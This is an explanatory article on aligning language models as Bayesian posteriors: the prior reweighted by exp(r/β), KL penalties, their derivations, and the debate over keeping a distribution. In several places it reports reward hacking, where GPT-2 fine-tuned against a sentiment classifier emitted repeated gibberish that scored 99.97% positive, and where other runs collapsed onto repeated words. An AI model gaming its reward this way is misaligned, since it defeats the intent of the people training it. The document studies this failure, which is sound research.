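# The aligned language model as a Bayesian posterior: a pretrained prior reweighted by exp(r/β)

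## Language models, reward models, Bayes' rule and KL divergence

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the internet, and then adjust it so that its responses are helpful, truthful and inoffensive. This adjustment is what people in the field usually mean by aligning a language model. Many alignment methods look quite different but aim for the same probability distribution over responses. It is the pretrained model's probability for each possible response, multiplied by the exponential of a score for how good the response is, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In symbols, the target is proportional to π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), where x is the prompt, y a response, π0 the pretrained model, r the score (or reward) and β a positive constant. A smaller β gives the reward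 more weight.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, has the same form. It multiplies a starting probability by a factor for the evidence, then rescales the result. So one can read the pretrained model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the factor for the evidence, and the aligned model as the posterior.

### Scoring and sampling a response

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response exists so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work on this subject, chooses among 50,257 of them. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) write it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

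π0(y|x) = π0(y₁|x) × π0(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π0(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long, so their probabilities are tiny, and in practice people add log probabilities instead of multiplying.

We can use the same product to sample a response or to score an existing one. To sample, we draw a token from the first distribution, append it, draw the next, and continue until the model emits an end marker. To score a response, whoever wrote it, we feed it through the network and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

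Pretraining adjusts the network to give high probability to its training text by minimising the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) points out that internet text contains insults, private data and falsehoods, and that a model that imitates the text well will imitate those too. Training therefore needs another way to tell good responses from bad ones.

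### Where rewards come from

A short program can score some responses. It runs the tests on a piece of code, or compares the last line of a calculation with the known answer, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. No such program exists for judging tact or the quality of a summary, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number.

The numbers do not come straight from people. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking labellers for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the ratings drifted during training, as labellers got used to the changing samples. They asked instead which of several responses was best. To turn choices into scores one needs a formula linking the two, and the usual one goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

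P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% for a response whose reward is higher by 1 and 88% for one higher by 2, and each further unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four responses at a time, so they modeled the probability of choosing response i as exp(r_i) divided by the sum of all four exponentials. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful or a descriptive style. For summaries they used 60,000.

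The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot fix the reward's overall level. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, and the constant also cancels when the target distribution is normalized. Noise in the choices is a bigger problem, because it means the reward model is estimating something people themselves judge only roughly. Two of the paid labellers picked the same best response out of four 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's authors agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

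### Bayes' rule in odds form

For two rival explanations of something one has observed, Bayes' rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observation would be under each explanation. Suppose Ann cooks dinner four nights for every one of Ben's. Ann uses garlic in one dinner out of ten, and Ben uses it in eight out of ten. Tonight the hall smells of garlic. The prior odds of Ann to Ben are 4 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 1 to 8. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 4 to 8, so the probability that Ben is cooking is two thirds.

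The target distribution for a language model behaves in the same way. For any two responses, the target odds are the pretrained model's odds times exp((r − r′)/β), where r and r′ are their rewards. If the pretrained model assigns one response an eighth of the probability of another, the two are equally likely under the target when the first response's reward is higher by β log 8, or about 2.1β. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) It is debatable whether the exponentiated reward should be called a likelihood, since nothing has literally been observed.

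### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q‖p) = sum over all items of q × log(q/p)

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over items drawn from q, of the natural log of q's probability for the item divided by p's. It is measured in nats. For example, p and q could be the probabilities a model gives to three possible replies to "How are you?" before and after some adjustment.

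| Reply | p | q | q log(q/p) | p log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, thanks | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.294 | 0.529 |
| Can't complain | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.255 | −0.092 |
| Splendid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.805 | −0.032 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | KL(q‖p) = 0.766 | KL(p‖q) = 0.405 |

The two totals differ because KL(q‖p) averages over q and KL(p‖q) averages over p. The large term in KL(q‖p) comes from "Splendid", which q produces a quarter of the time and p hardly ever. That reply adds little to KL(p‖q) because p produces it so rarely. If the adjusted model always produces "Fine, thanks", KL(q‖p) is only 0.105, while KL(p‖q) is infinite because q gives zero probability to replies that p sometimes produces. KL(q‖p) therefore penalizes q lightly for dropping replies and heavily for adding ones that are unlikely under p.

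Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, notes that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is asymmetric and is not a true distance, and adding its two directions together does not make it one. It still behaves in some respects like squared distance in ordinary geometry, and it satisfies a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

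KL is also easy to estimate for language models, at least when one can sample from q, the adjusted model. One draws responses from it, computes each response's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences.

### What goes wrong with reward alone

Suppose a developer trains the model simply to earn the highest expected reward. Expected reward is an average weighted by the responses' probabilities, so shifting probability from a response that scores 0.8 to one that scores 0.9 always raises it, however natural the one and however odd the other. The shifting stops paying only when the top scorer has all the probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it needs neither a faulty reward nor a poor search: with both perfect, the optimum still puts everything on the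 single best response, or on the several best if there is a tie. (Not everyone thinks that is a bad outcome when the reward is right.)

The usual illustration comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with a reward of 1 if the text contained the word "Paris" and 0 if it did not. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 uses the word in about 5 texts out of 10,000. Countless different sentences mention Paris, and repeating the word does not increase the reward. Yet training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, produced text that repeated the word over and over. The same happened with other words. When the required word was "Vampire", one string consisting almost entirely of that word appeared 1,576 times in 10,000 samples.

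In the Paris example, maximising the 0-or-1 reward allows the model to repeat the city's name but doesn't require it, because varied, fluent sentences that mention Paris score just as well. Training probably leads to repetition because saying a word many times is a safe way of saying it at least once. Another run by Khalifa and colleagues shows the strict form of collapse. The reward was GPT-2's own probability for the text, set to zero if the required word was missing, and a reward like this typically has a single maximum. For "Vampire", all 10,000 samples were the same line of rules from a trading card. That line is good English, so collapse and gibberish are separate problems.

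A language model can learn to produce gibberish when its reward comes from a neural network that can be fooled. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in ways that a classifier would score as positive in sentiment. When that score was the only term in the objective, the model continued unrelated passages with the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and text like this received an average score equivalent to 99.97% positive.

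Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for leaving the pretrained model behind. The objective becomes

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π‖π0)

They gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety, and it keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. It also defines part of the task, because labellers judged only style and closeness to the pretrained model had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness alone, the output was more varied gibberish with the same high score. So variety is not enough to prevent gibberish unless it is the kind found in the pretrained model's text.

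The KL penalty also discourages the tuned model from collapsing onto a single response. If the model always gives one response y, its KL divergence from the pretrained model is −log π0(y|x). If the pretrained model gave y a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the divergence is about 46 nats. The reward then has to offset a penalty of 46β, which is large unless β is small.

In practice the penalty only partly solved the problem. Khalifa and colleagues ran the penalised method on 17 tasks and found a serious lack of variety in 5 of them. On one task, 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. This probably happened because the training run never reached the objective's optimum. With a 0-or-1 reward, the optimum keeps the passing texts in the same proportions to one another as in GPT-2, and that sentence does not make up such a large share of GPT-2's passing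 texts.

### Where the exponential form comes from

The formula is much older than language models. Csiszár studied a projection problem, which is to find the distribution closest in KL divergence to a given distribution R among all those under which certain quantities have prescribed averages. If a distribution proportional to R times the exponential of a weighted sum of those quantities meets the constraints, it is the solution. When R is a pretrained model π0 and the only quantity is the reward r, this solution is proportional to π0 exp(r/β), and the prescribed average reward determines β. Csiszár was extending work by Solomon Kullback, and noted that physicists knew the problem as entropy maximisation.

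Control theorists also arrived at exponential reweighting, by studying how agents should act. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this part of the history. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) independently studied agents that are penalised for departing from some default behaviour. In Todorov's version, the penalty is a KL divergence, and the best policy is the default reweighted by an exponential. Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (2010) is the special case in which the default gives every action equal probability.

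In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to sequence models. They treated each next token as an action and a trained recurrent network as the default, and maximised reward minus KL. They generated melodies and molecules written as strings, using rules of music theory and measures of drug-likeness as rewards. Ziegler and colleagues adopted their penalty and applied it to English text and human preferences. They also wrote down the optimal policy, π0 times exp(r/β), and estimated the best reward available at a given KL by reweighting many continuations drawn from the pretrained model. Their tuned models fell well short of that estimate until they were trained for longer.

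Khalifa and colleagues returned to the projection problem. They wrote down the target distribution first, then trained a model to approximate it. For the Paris task, the target is GPT-2 with every text that lacks the word "Paris" removed and the probabilities of the remaining texts multiplied by 2,000. Its KL from GPT-2 is log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and no model that always mentions Paris can have a smaller one.

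Dymetman, who co-wrote that work, judges that language model researchers largely rediscovered the older results independently. That is perhaps a bit harsh on Jaques and colleagues, who cite Todorov and describe their method as KL control. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues added the Bayesian interpretation, in which the pretrained model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training with a KL penalty approximates the posterior.

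## Writing down the target distribution

For a prompt x, the target gives each response y the probability

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π0 is again the prior and r the reward, and exp(r(x, y)/β) is the response's weight. β has the same units as the reward: it is the amount of reward that justifies one nat of departure from the prior. The partition function Z(x), which does the rescaling, is the sum of π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. It is also the average weight of a response drawn from the prior. It varies from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. (For a real model the sum has far too many terms to compute.)

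Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and reinforcement-learning researchers call it the softmax or Boltzmann policy, as Dymetman notes. Papers on language models often call it the tilted distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses λ instead of β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses β for what is 1/β here, so a larger β in that paper gives the reward more weight.

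### A three-response example

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to some prompt, and β is 1.

| Response | Prior π0 | Reward r | Weight exp(r) | Prior × weight | Target π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.004 | 0.421 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | Z = 2.384 | 1.000 |

C goes from the rarest response to the most common. A has the lowest reward, but the model still gives it 29% of the time because the prior favoured it strongly. Expected reward rises from 0.40 under the prior to about 1.55 under the target, and the KL divergence of the target from the prior is about 0.68 nats.

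### Deriving the target from the objective

Many distributions would raise the expected reward, but only this one maximises the KL-regularised objective, J(π) = expected reward − β KL(π‖π0). Ziegler and colleagues stated the result in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave a short proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves it line by line. The steps for a single prompt, with x omitted from the notation, are as follows.

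Written as one sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))]

Take −β outside the sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the log of exp(r(y)/β), it can go inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

By the definition of the target, the denominator is Z times π*(y). Z is the same for every response, so its logarithm comes out of the sum. What remains in the sum is a KL divergence:

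J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser of J, and the maximum is β log Z. In the example, the target's expected reward minus its KL from the prior is 1.549 − 0.680 = 0.869, which is the logarithm of 2.384.

The identity also gives the score of every other model. It falls short of the best value by exactly β times its KL divergence from the target, a quantity that *How to post-train on a surrogate* calls its regret. Here are four models for the same three responses:

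| Model | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
| Always C | 3.000 | 2.996 | 0.004 | 0.864 |
| One third each | 1.333 | 0.481 | 0.852 | 0.016 |
| The target | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.869 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.869 in every row, apart from rounding. Always giving the best response scores worse than leaving the model unchanged, because the penalty cancels almost all of the reward. Choosing at random among the three responses scores nearly as well as the target, but only because of the numbers in this example.

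With many prompts, J is an average over prompts, and each prompt has its own target and its own Z(x). A model free to give any distribution for any prompt can match all the targets at once, but a real network may be unable to represent them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the identity still applies within any restricted set of models, so the model with the highest J is the one with the lowest KL(π‖π*). That model can still be quite unlike the target. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that many popular training algorithms optimise approximations to J rather than J itself.

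Fan derives the target by calculus instead. One differentiates J with respect to each response's probability, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total at one, and sets the result to zero. Because J is strictly concave, the one solution is the maximum. At that solution, the reward minus β times the log of π*/π0 is the same for every response, and rearranging the formula for the target shows that this common value is β log Z:

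r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = β log Z

β log Z is therefore also a break-even reward. A response gains probability if its reward is above β log Z and loses probability if its reward is below it. In the example the break-even reward is 0.869, so B, with a reward of 1, rises in probability from 0.25 to 0.285. If C's reward were 5 instead of 3, the break-even reward would be above 1 and B would lose probability, even though its own reward had not changed.

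### When Z is finite

The derivation requires Z to be finite and positive. If developers cap the length of responses, there are finitely many possible responses, and finite rewards are enough. Without a cap there are infinitely many, but an upper bound on the rewards is enough to keep Z finite. If no reward exceeds M, no weight exceeds exp(M/β), and neither does Z, because it is an average of the weights. Rewards can be arbitrarily low, as long as some response the prior can produce has a weight above zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) assumes a bound on the reward and derives from it that Z is finite and positive.

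A reward for length can make Z infinite. Suppose the prior stops after exactly n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is n. At β = 1, responses of length n contribute (e/2)ⁿ to Z. These contributions grow with n, so their sum is infinite and there is no target distribution. There is also no best model, because a model can always increase J by writing longer responses. The penalty prevents this only when β is above 1/log 2, or about 1.44.

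The algebra does not depend on y being text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the same identity, with explicit conditions on Z, and applies it to both a generator's outputs and the random noise it turns into those outputs.

### What the reward changes and what it leaves alone

Z cancels in the odds between two responses. The prior odds of C to A are 1 to 14, and the reward difference of 3 multiplies them by e³, or about 20.1, to give target odds of about 1.43 to 1. The same calculation works for a real model, where nobody knows Z, using two log-probabilities and two rewards.

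If two responses have the same reward, their relative odds are the same in the target as in the prior. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) explains why by grouping responses by reward. Moving probability within a group leaves the expected reward unchanged, so only the KL penalty matters, and that penalty is lowest when the group keeps the prior's proportions. This preserves the prior's faults as well as its variety. If half of the prior's top-scoring answers contain an invented citation that the reward model does not detect, half of the target's top-scoring answers will too.

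**Adding a constant.** Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target, because the constant cancels out, as it does in the predicted choices. Adding 10 to the three rewards in the example multiplies Z by about 22,000 and raises the break-even reward to 10.869, but the probabilities are still 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. The constant may differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards have the same optimum. A higher β log Z on one prompt than on another is therefore evidence that the model does better there only if the reward's zero point means the same thing on both.

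Scaling the rewards changes the target. Doubling them all has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

Nearly every model is the target for some reward. If a model π can produce the same responses as the prior π0, then defining the reward as β log(π/π0) makes Z equal to 1 and the target equal to π. Saying that a model matches the target is therefore informative only if the reward was chosen independently of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same construction to treat a tuned model as an implicit reward function.

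When the reward is a sum r₁ + r₂, one can reweight the prior by exp(r₁/β), treat the result as a new prior, and reweight that by exp(r₂/β), because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Either order gives the same target. For example, the rewards 0, 1 and 3 are the sum of (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Reweighting by the first set turns the prior into 0.462, 0.448 and 0.090. Reweighting by the second multiplies the last of these by e², and rescaling then gives 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421, the same probabilities as using the full reward at once. The two partition functions, 1.515 and 1.573, multiply to 2.384, the partition function for the full reward. Each reward can also have its own β, so helpfulness and brevity, for example, can be weighted differently.

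The same rule applies when developers train in rounds and use each round's result as the reference for the next. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses this set-up. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward, m rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/m. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the pull towards the original model, even though the penalty in the code has not changed. For example, ProRL, a training recipe for reasoning models, combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies this recipe.

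**Using the prior as its own reward.** Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for the response. The target is then proportional to π0 raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which makes likely responses more likely without any outside information about quality. Setting β = 1 squares the probabilities, and after normalisation our three responses would have probabilities of about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. Their expected reward on the original scale would fall from 0.40 to 0.13, because the model's most likely response happens to be the worst one. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true reward depends on how the true reward and the model's log-probability vary together. In their experiments on reasoning tasks, this sharpening helped when the two were aligned.

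### Zero priors and finite penalties

A response with a prior probability of zero has a target probability of zero, whatever its reward. In the objective, the penalty KL(π‖π0) is infinite if π can produce a response that π0 cannot, as *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes, so no finite reward can offset it. Under KL(π0‖π), the penalty for producing such a response would be finite.

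Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that every finite response the generation rules permit has some probability, though many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would contain one. Reweighting may not raise their probability enough. A fourth response in the example, with a reward of 3 and a prior probability of 10⁻¹², would have a target probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹², which is still too low for it to be sampled in practice. Its reward would have to be higher by many multiples of β for it to have a realistic chance of appearing.

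For the same reason, a finite penalty never removes a response. A penalty of 5 at β = 1 divides a response's weight by e⁵, or about 148. Suppose 1% of the prior's responses are harmful, and each harmful response has a reward of −5 while all others have 0. The harmful share under the target is then about 1 in 14,700. A service that answers a million prompts a day would still give about 68 harmful responses daily, compared with 10,000 under the prior. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls such methods support-preserving, because any response that had positive probability before still has it afterwards. The paper contrasts them with an ideal eliminator, which multiplies the probability of every harmful response by zero, the equivalent of an infinite penalty.

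### Yes/no checks and the filtered model

Sometimes a developer does want to rule responses out. The weight is then 1 for a response that passes some check and 0 for one that fails:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × b(x, y) / Z(x), where b is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail

The result is the filtered model, which is the prior conditioned on passing the check, like the target in the Paris task. Z is now the share of the prior's responses that pass, so the filtered model is defined only if that share is above zero. If B and C pass in the example and A fails, Z is 0.30 and the filtered model gives B 83% of the time and C 17%. Because both pass, B is still five times as likely as C, as it was under the prior.

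Korbak and colleagues illustrate this case with a dialogue system that must never curse. The formula in their paper mistakenly sets the indicator to 1 when the text contains a curse, which would produce a system that always curses. The indicator should be 1 for text without a curse and 0 for text with one.

Many models pass every time, including one that always repeats a single correct answer. Dymetman shows that the filtered model is the closest of them to the prior, with a KL divergence of −log Z, or 1.20 nats in the example. So a model can pass every time and still keep the prior's variety among passing responses.

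Using the checker's 0-or-1 score as the reward in the original formula gives a different target from using it as the weight. With the score as the reward, a passing response has weight exp(1/β) and a failing one has weight 1. At β = 1, the pass rate in the example rises from 30% to 54%, compared with 100% for the filtered model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that this target approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero.

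At any β, though, a 0-or-1 reward raises the target probability of every correct response, since its weight is above the average. Wu and colleagues sampled up to thousands of answers per question from models before and after training on automatically checked rewards. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved but, surprisingly, failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck in sampling may explain some of the losses, and the test questions may not have been used in training. But the target would make those correct answers more likely, so the losses are probably due to training that did not reach it.

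## What makes the target a posterior, and whether to aim for one

Bayes' rule starts from an observation, and a reward is only a number. To make the Bayesian reading exact, we have to invent something to observe. Suppose each response is either acceptable or not, with probability

P(acceptable | x, y) = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. Subtracting it keeps the value between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Now someone draws a response from the prior and tells us only that it was acceptable. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was y:

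P(y | x, acceptable) = π0(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β) / P(acceptable | x)

The constant factor exp(−r_max/β) cancels, and the result is π*. For the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | Draws from the prior | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 5.0% | 349 | 29.4% |
| B | 2,500 | 13.5% | 338 | 28.5% |
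| C | 500 | 100% | 500 | 42.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,187 | 100% |

Korbak and colleagues give this construction in an appendix, for β = 1 and rewards that are never above zero.

Nobody has observed the event, though, and no labeller accepts responses with these probabilities. The formula was chosen because it gives the desired posterior. The overall acceptance rate is also arbitrary, since replacing r_max with 4 would lower it from 11.9% to 4.4% of the prior's responses without changing the posterior. If rewards have no upper limit, no such event exists, even when Z is finite and the target exists.

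The comparisons people actually make have a different likelihood. Suppose a labeller preferred the model's response to a fixed rival with a reward of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A, B and C beat this rival 27%, 50% and 88% of the time, and conditioning the prior on a win gives them probabilities of 53%, 35% and 12%. C gains far less than it does under the target, because the probability of winning levels off near 1 while the exponential keeps growing. The posterior matches the target only if the rival is much better than anything the model produces. Against a rival with a reward of 10, the posterior is again 29%, 29% and 42%. So at β = 1 the target is roughly the prior conditioned on beating a much better response.

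The likelihood is real in one case, which Korbak and colleagues illustrate with a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the weight exp(r/β) is that probability, and the target is the prior conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.1, the weight is the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all judged the text inoffensive. Two texts with probabilities of 90% and 50% then differ in weight by a factor of about 357 instead of 1.8. A developer who has one verdict and sets β to 0.1 is counting that verdict ten times. The online note *rlhf intro* points out that a large β makes all text look equally satisfactory.

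### Updating on a loss instead of a likelihood

Statisticians have a similar problem when they want to learn about a quantity without modelling how the data arose. A city may want to estimate its median income without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of incomes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss, a number for how badly a candidate value θ fits the data. For the median, the loss could be the total distance between θ and the observed incomes. The update is

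posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × loss(θ, data))

where w is a positive weight. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, this is ordinary Bayes. *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) summarises the reasoning behind the rule: a combined loss, made up of the expected loss and the divergence from the prior, has the form of a KL divergence from an exponentially reweighted prior. That is the same algebra as the derivation of π*, with the response in place of θ, −r in place of the loss and 1/β in place of w.

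Bissiri, Holmes and Walker regard the result as a valid update of beliefs rather than an approximation, so the choice of w matters a great deal. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses the need to calibrate w against the prior, because anyone who holds the posterior as a belief should be willing to offer bets at its odds.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) is stricter. It shows that a loss-based posterior is a belief posterior (an ordinary conditional belief) if and only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. With any other loss, the result is a decision posterior, which is the best way to randomise given the loss and the penalty for moving away from the baseline.

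By this test, most alignment targets are decision posteriors, so they are posteriors only in the form of their formula. People can bet on the median income because it has a true value. But a probability of 42% for response C is how often the model should produce C, not a degree of belief that C is the true response. The exceptions are targets built from rewards that are log-probabilities of some event, or from the yes/no checks that define the filtered model.

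### The case for treating alignment as inference

Korbak and colleagues think the Bayesian reading is useful because it explains where the KL penalty comes from. For someone who starts from reward maximisation, the penalty looks like a patch. It appears without any patching if one starts from the posterior and asks how to approximate it. A standard method is variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior, by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the observation. Here the bound is

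log P(acceptable | x) ≥ (average of (r − r_max)/β under π) − KL(π‖π0)

The right-hand side is J(π)/β minus a constant, so training with the KL penalty is variational inference. In the three-response example, the log-probability of acceptance is log 0.1187, or −2.13. The right-hand side equals this value when π is the target and −2.60 when π is the unchanged prior.

Any likelihood would produce the KL term. Choosing the exponential one means that the reward enters the objective unaltered. With the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the model would instead maximise the average log-probability of winning, minus the same KL term. The argument therefore justifies the penalty for someone who has already decided to condition the prior on something, but it is less useful to someone who doubts that conditioning is the right aim.

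The Bayesian reading also separates defining the target from approximating it. If a tuned model misbehaves, either the target expressed the wrong preferences or the training missed the target, and the remedies differ. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, for example, the repeated sentence about supporting journalism was a failure of approximation. The separation also means that discarding bad samples and fine-tuning the network are two ways to reach the same distribution, so a developer can test a target by slow sampling before paying for a training run. Korbak thinks defining the target is the more neglected task, since people rarely treat the target as something they can write down and analyse. Even critics of the paper found the distinction between the two tasks valuable.

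Korbak and colleagues then ask which part of "RL with KL penalties" explains its success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. Khalifa and colleagues' method, which minimises a divergence without reinforcement learning, works well and gets comparable results. It minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which is not a reinforcement-learning objective because it averages over the target's responses instead of the model's own. From this "double dissociation", Korbak and colleagues conclude that the divergence accounts for the success, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

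Later practice has weakened the first half of the dissociation. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training from human feedback, reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. These models learn from automatic checkers, which are usually harder to fool than the learned reward models of 2022. Some restraint remains without the penalty. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, limits how far a single update can move the model, and Korbak counts such limits as implicit KL penalties. But PPO measures each step from a recent version of the model, so small moves can add up over a long run. According to Lambert, regularisation came back with large-scale tool use, but it is now meant to limit drift from the distribution that generated the training samples, rather than from a fixed reference.

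Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on how to choose settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why expected reward during training grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The target does follow such a law in the simple case where rewards under the prior are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, since its gain in expected reward is then σ√(2KL) at every β. It is less clear why a training run that has not yet reached its target should follow the same curve.

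### Objections to keeping a distribution

When Korbak posted the argument online, several alignment researchers questioned whether anyone should want the posterior. In the three-response example, always giving C earns almost twice the target's expected reward, and the target scores higher on J only because of the penalty. The critics argued that if the reward captures everything one cares about, the optimal action is not random, and the model should give whichever response looks best given its beliefs. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, disagreed with the paper's claim that we would not want a model to give only the truly best response.

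The paper had partly conceded the point, noting in a footnote that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output. The footnote also gives two benefits of a full distribution. Larger models' probabilities are often well calibrated, so they measure uncertainty. The single most probable output is also frequently poor, and methods that use many samples, such as taking the most common answer from several attempts, improve on it. These benefits don't fully answer the critics. The most probable output is not the one with the highest reward, and a majority vote uses random samples to reach one answer. The calibrated probabilities are those of the pretrained model, and reweighting them by a reward may destroy their calibration.

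Variety is a better reason for wanting a distribution, since someone who asks for ten ideas wants ten different ones. The critics replied that the reward should then include variety, for example by giving the tenth idea a lower score if it resembles the first nine. Kirk argued more generally that diversity belongs in the objective if it matters. Staying close to web text is an indirect way to get ten different ideas, and it fails if the prior is repetitive on the subject.

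The easiest way to add variety to the objective is a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which amounts to a prior that treats all token strings alike. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 GPT-2 tokens, almost all of them nonsense. If one string in 10⁴⁰ were fluent, fluent text would need a reward about 92β higher than nonsense to make up half of the output. This is probably why Ziegler and colleagues got varied gibberish with such a bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that entropy-based training without a reference model struggles online, when the model learns from its own fresh samples, although SimPO, which also has no reference model, succeeds with a fixed set of comparisons. An entropy bonus is therefore a poor substitute for a pretrained prior. These results have little bearing on rewards that penalize responses for repeating one another.

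A more basic complaint was that staying close to web text is a stopgap, and that developers should eventually capture what people care about more accurately and optimise that. The critic still favoured a KL penalty for practical reasons: it keeps the model exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. Korbak replied that a Bayesian should not trust the reward model blindly. Web text contains human knowledge, reasoning and values, so it may already be roughly in line with human preferences. If it is, the reward model only has to be right about text of that kind, and the prior encodes some of the preferences the reward model would otherwise have to capture. Another participant doubted that people will ever give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth, and saw closeness to existing data as an important protection against bad feedback.

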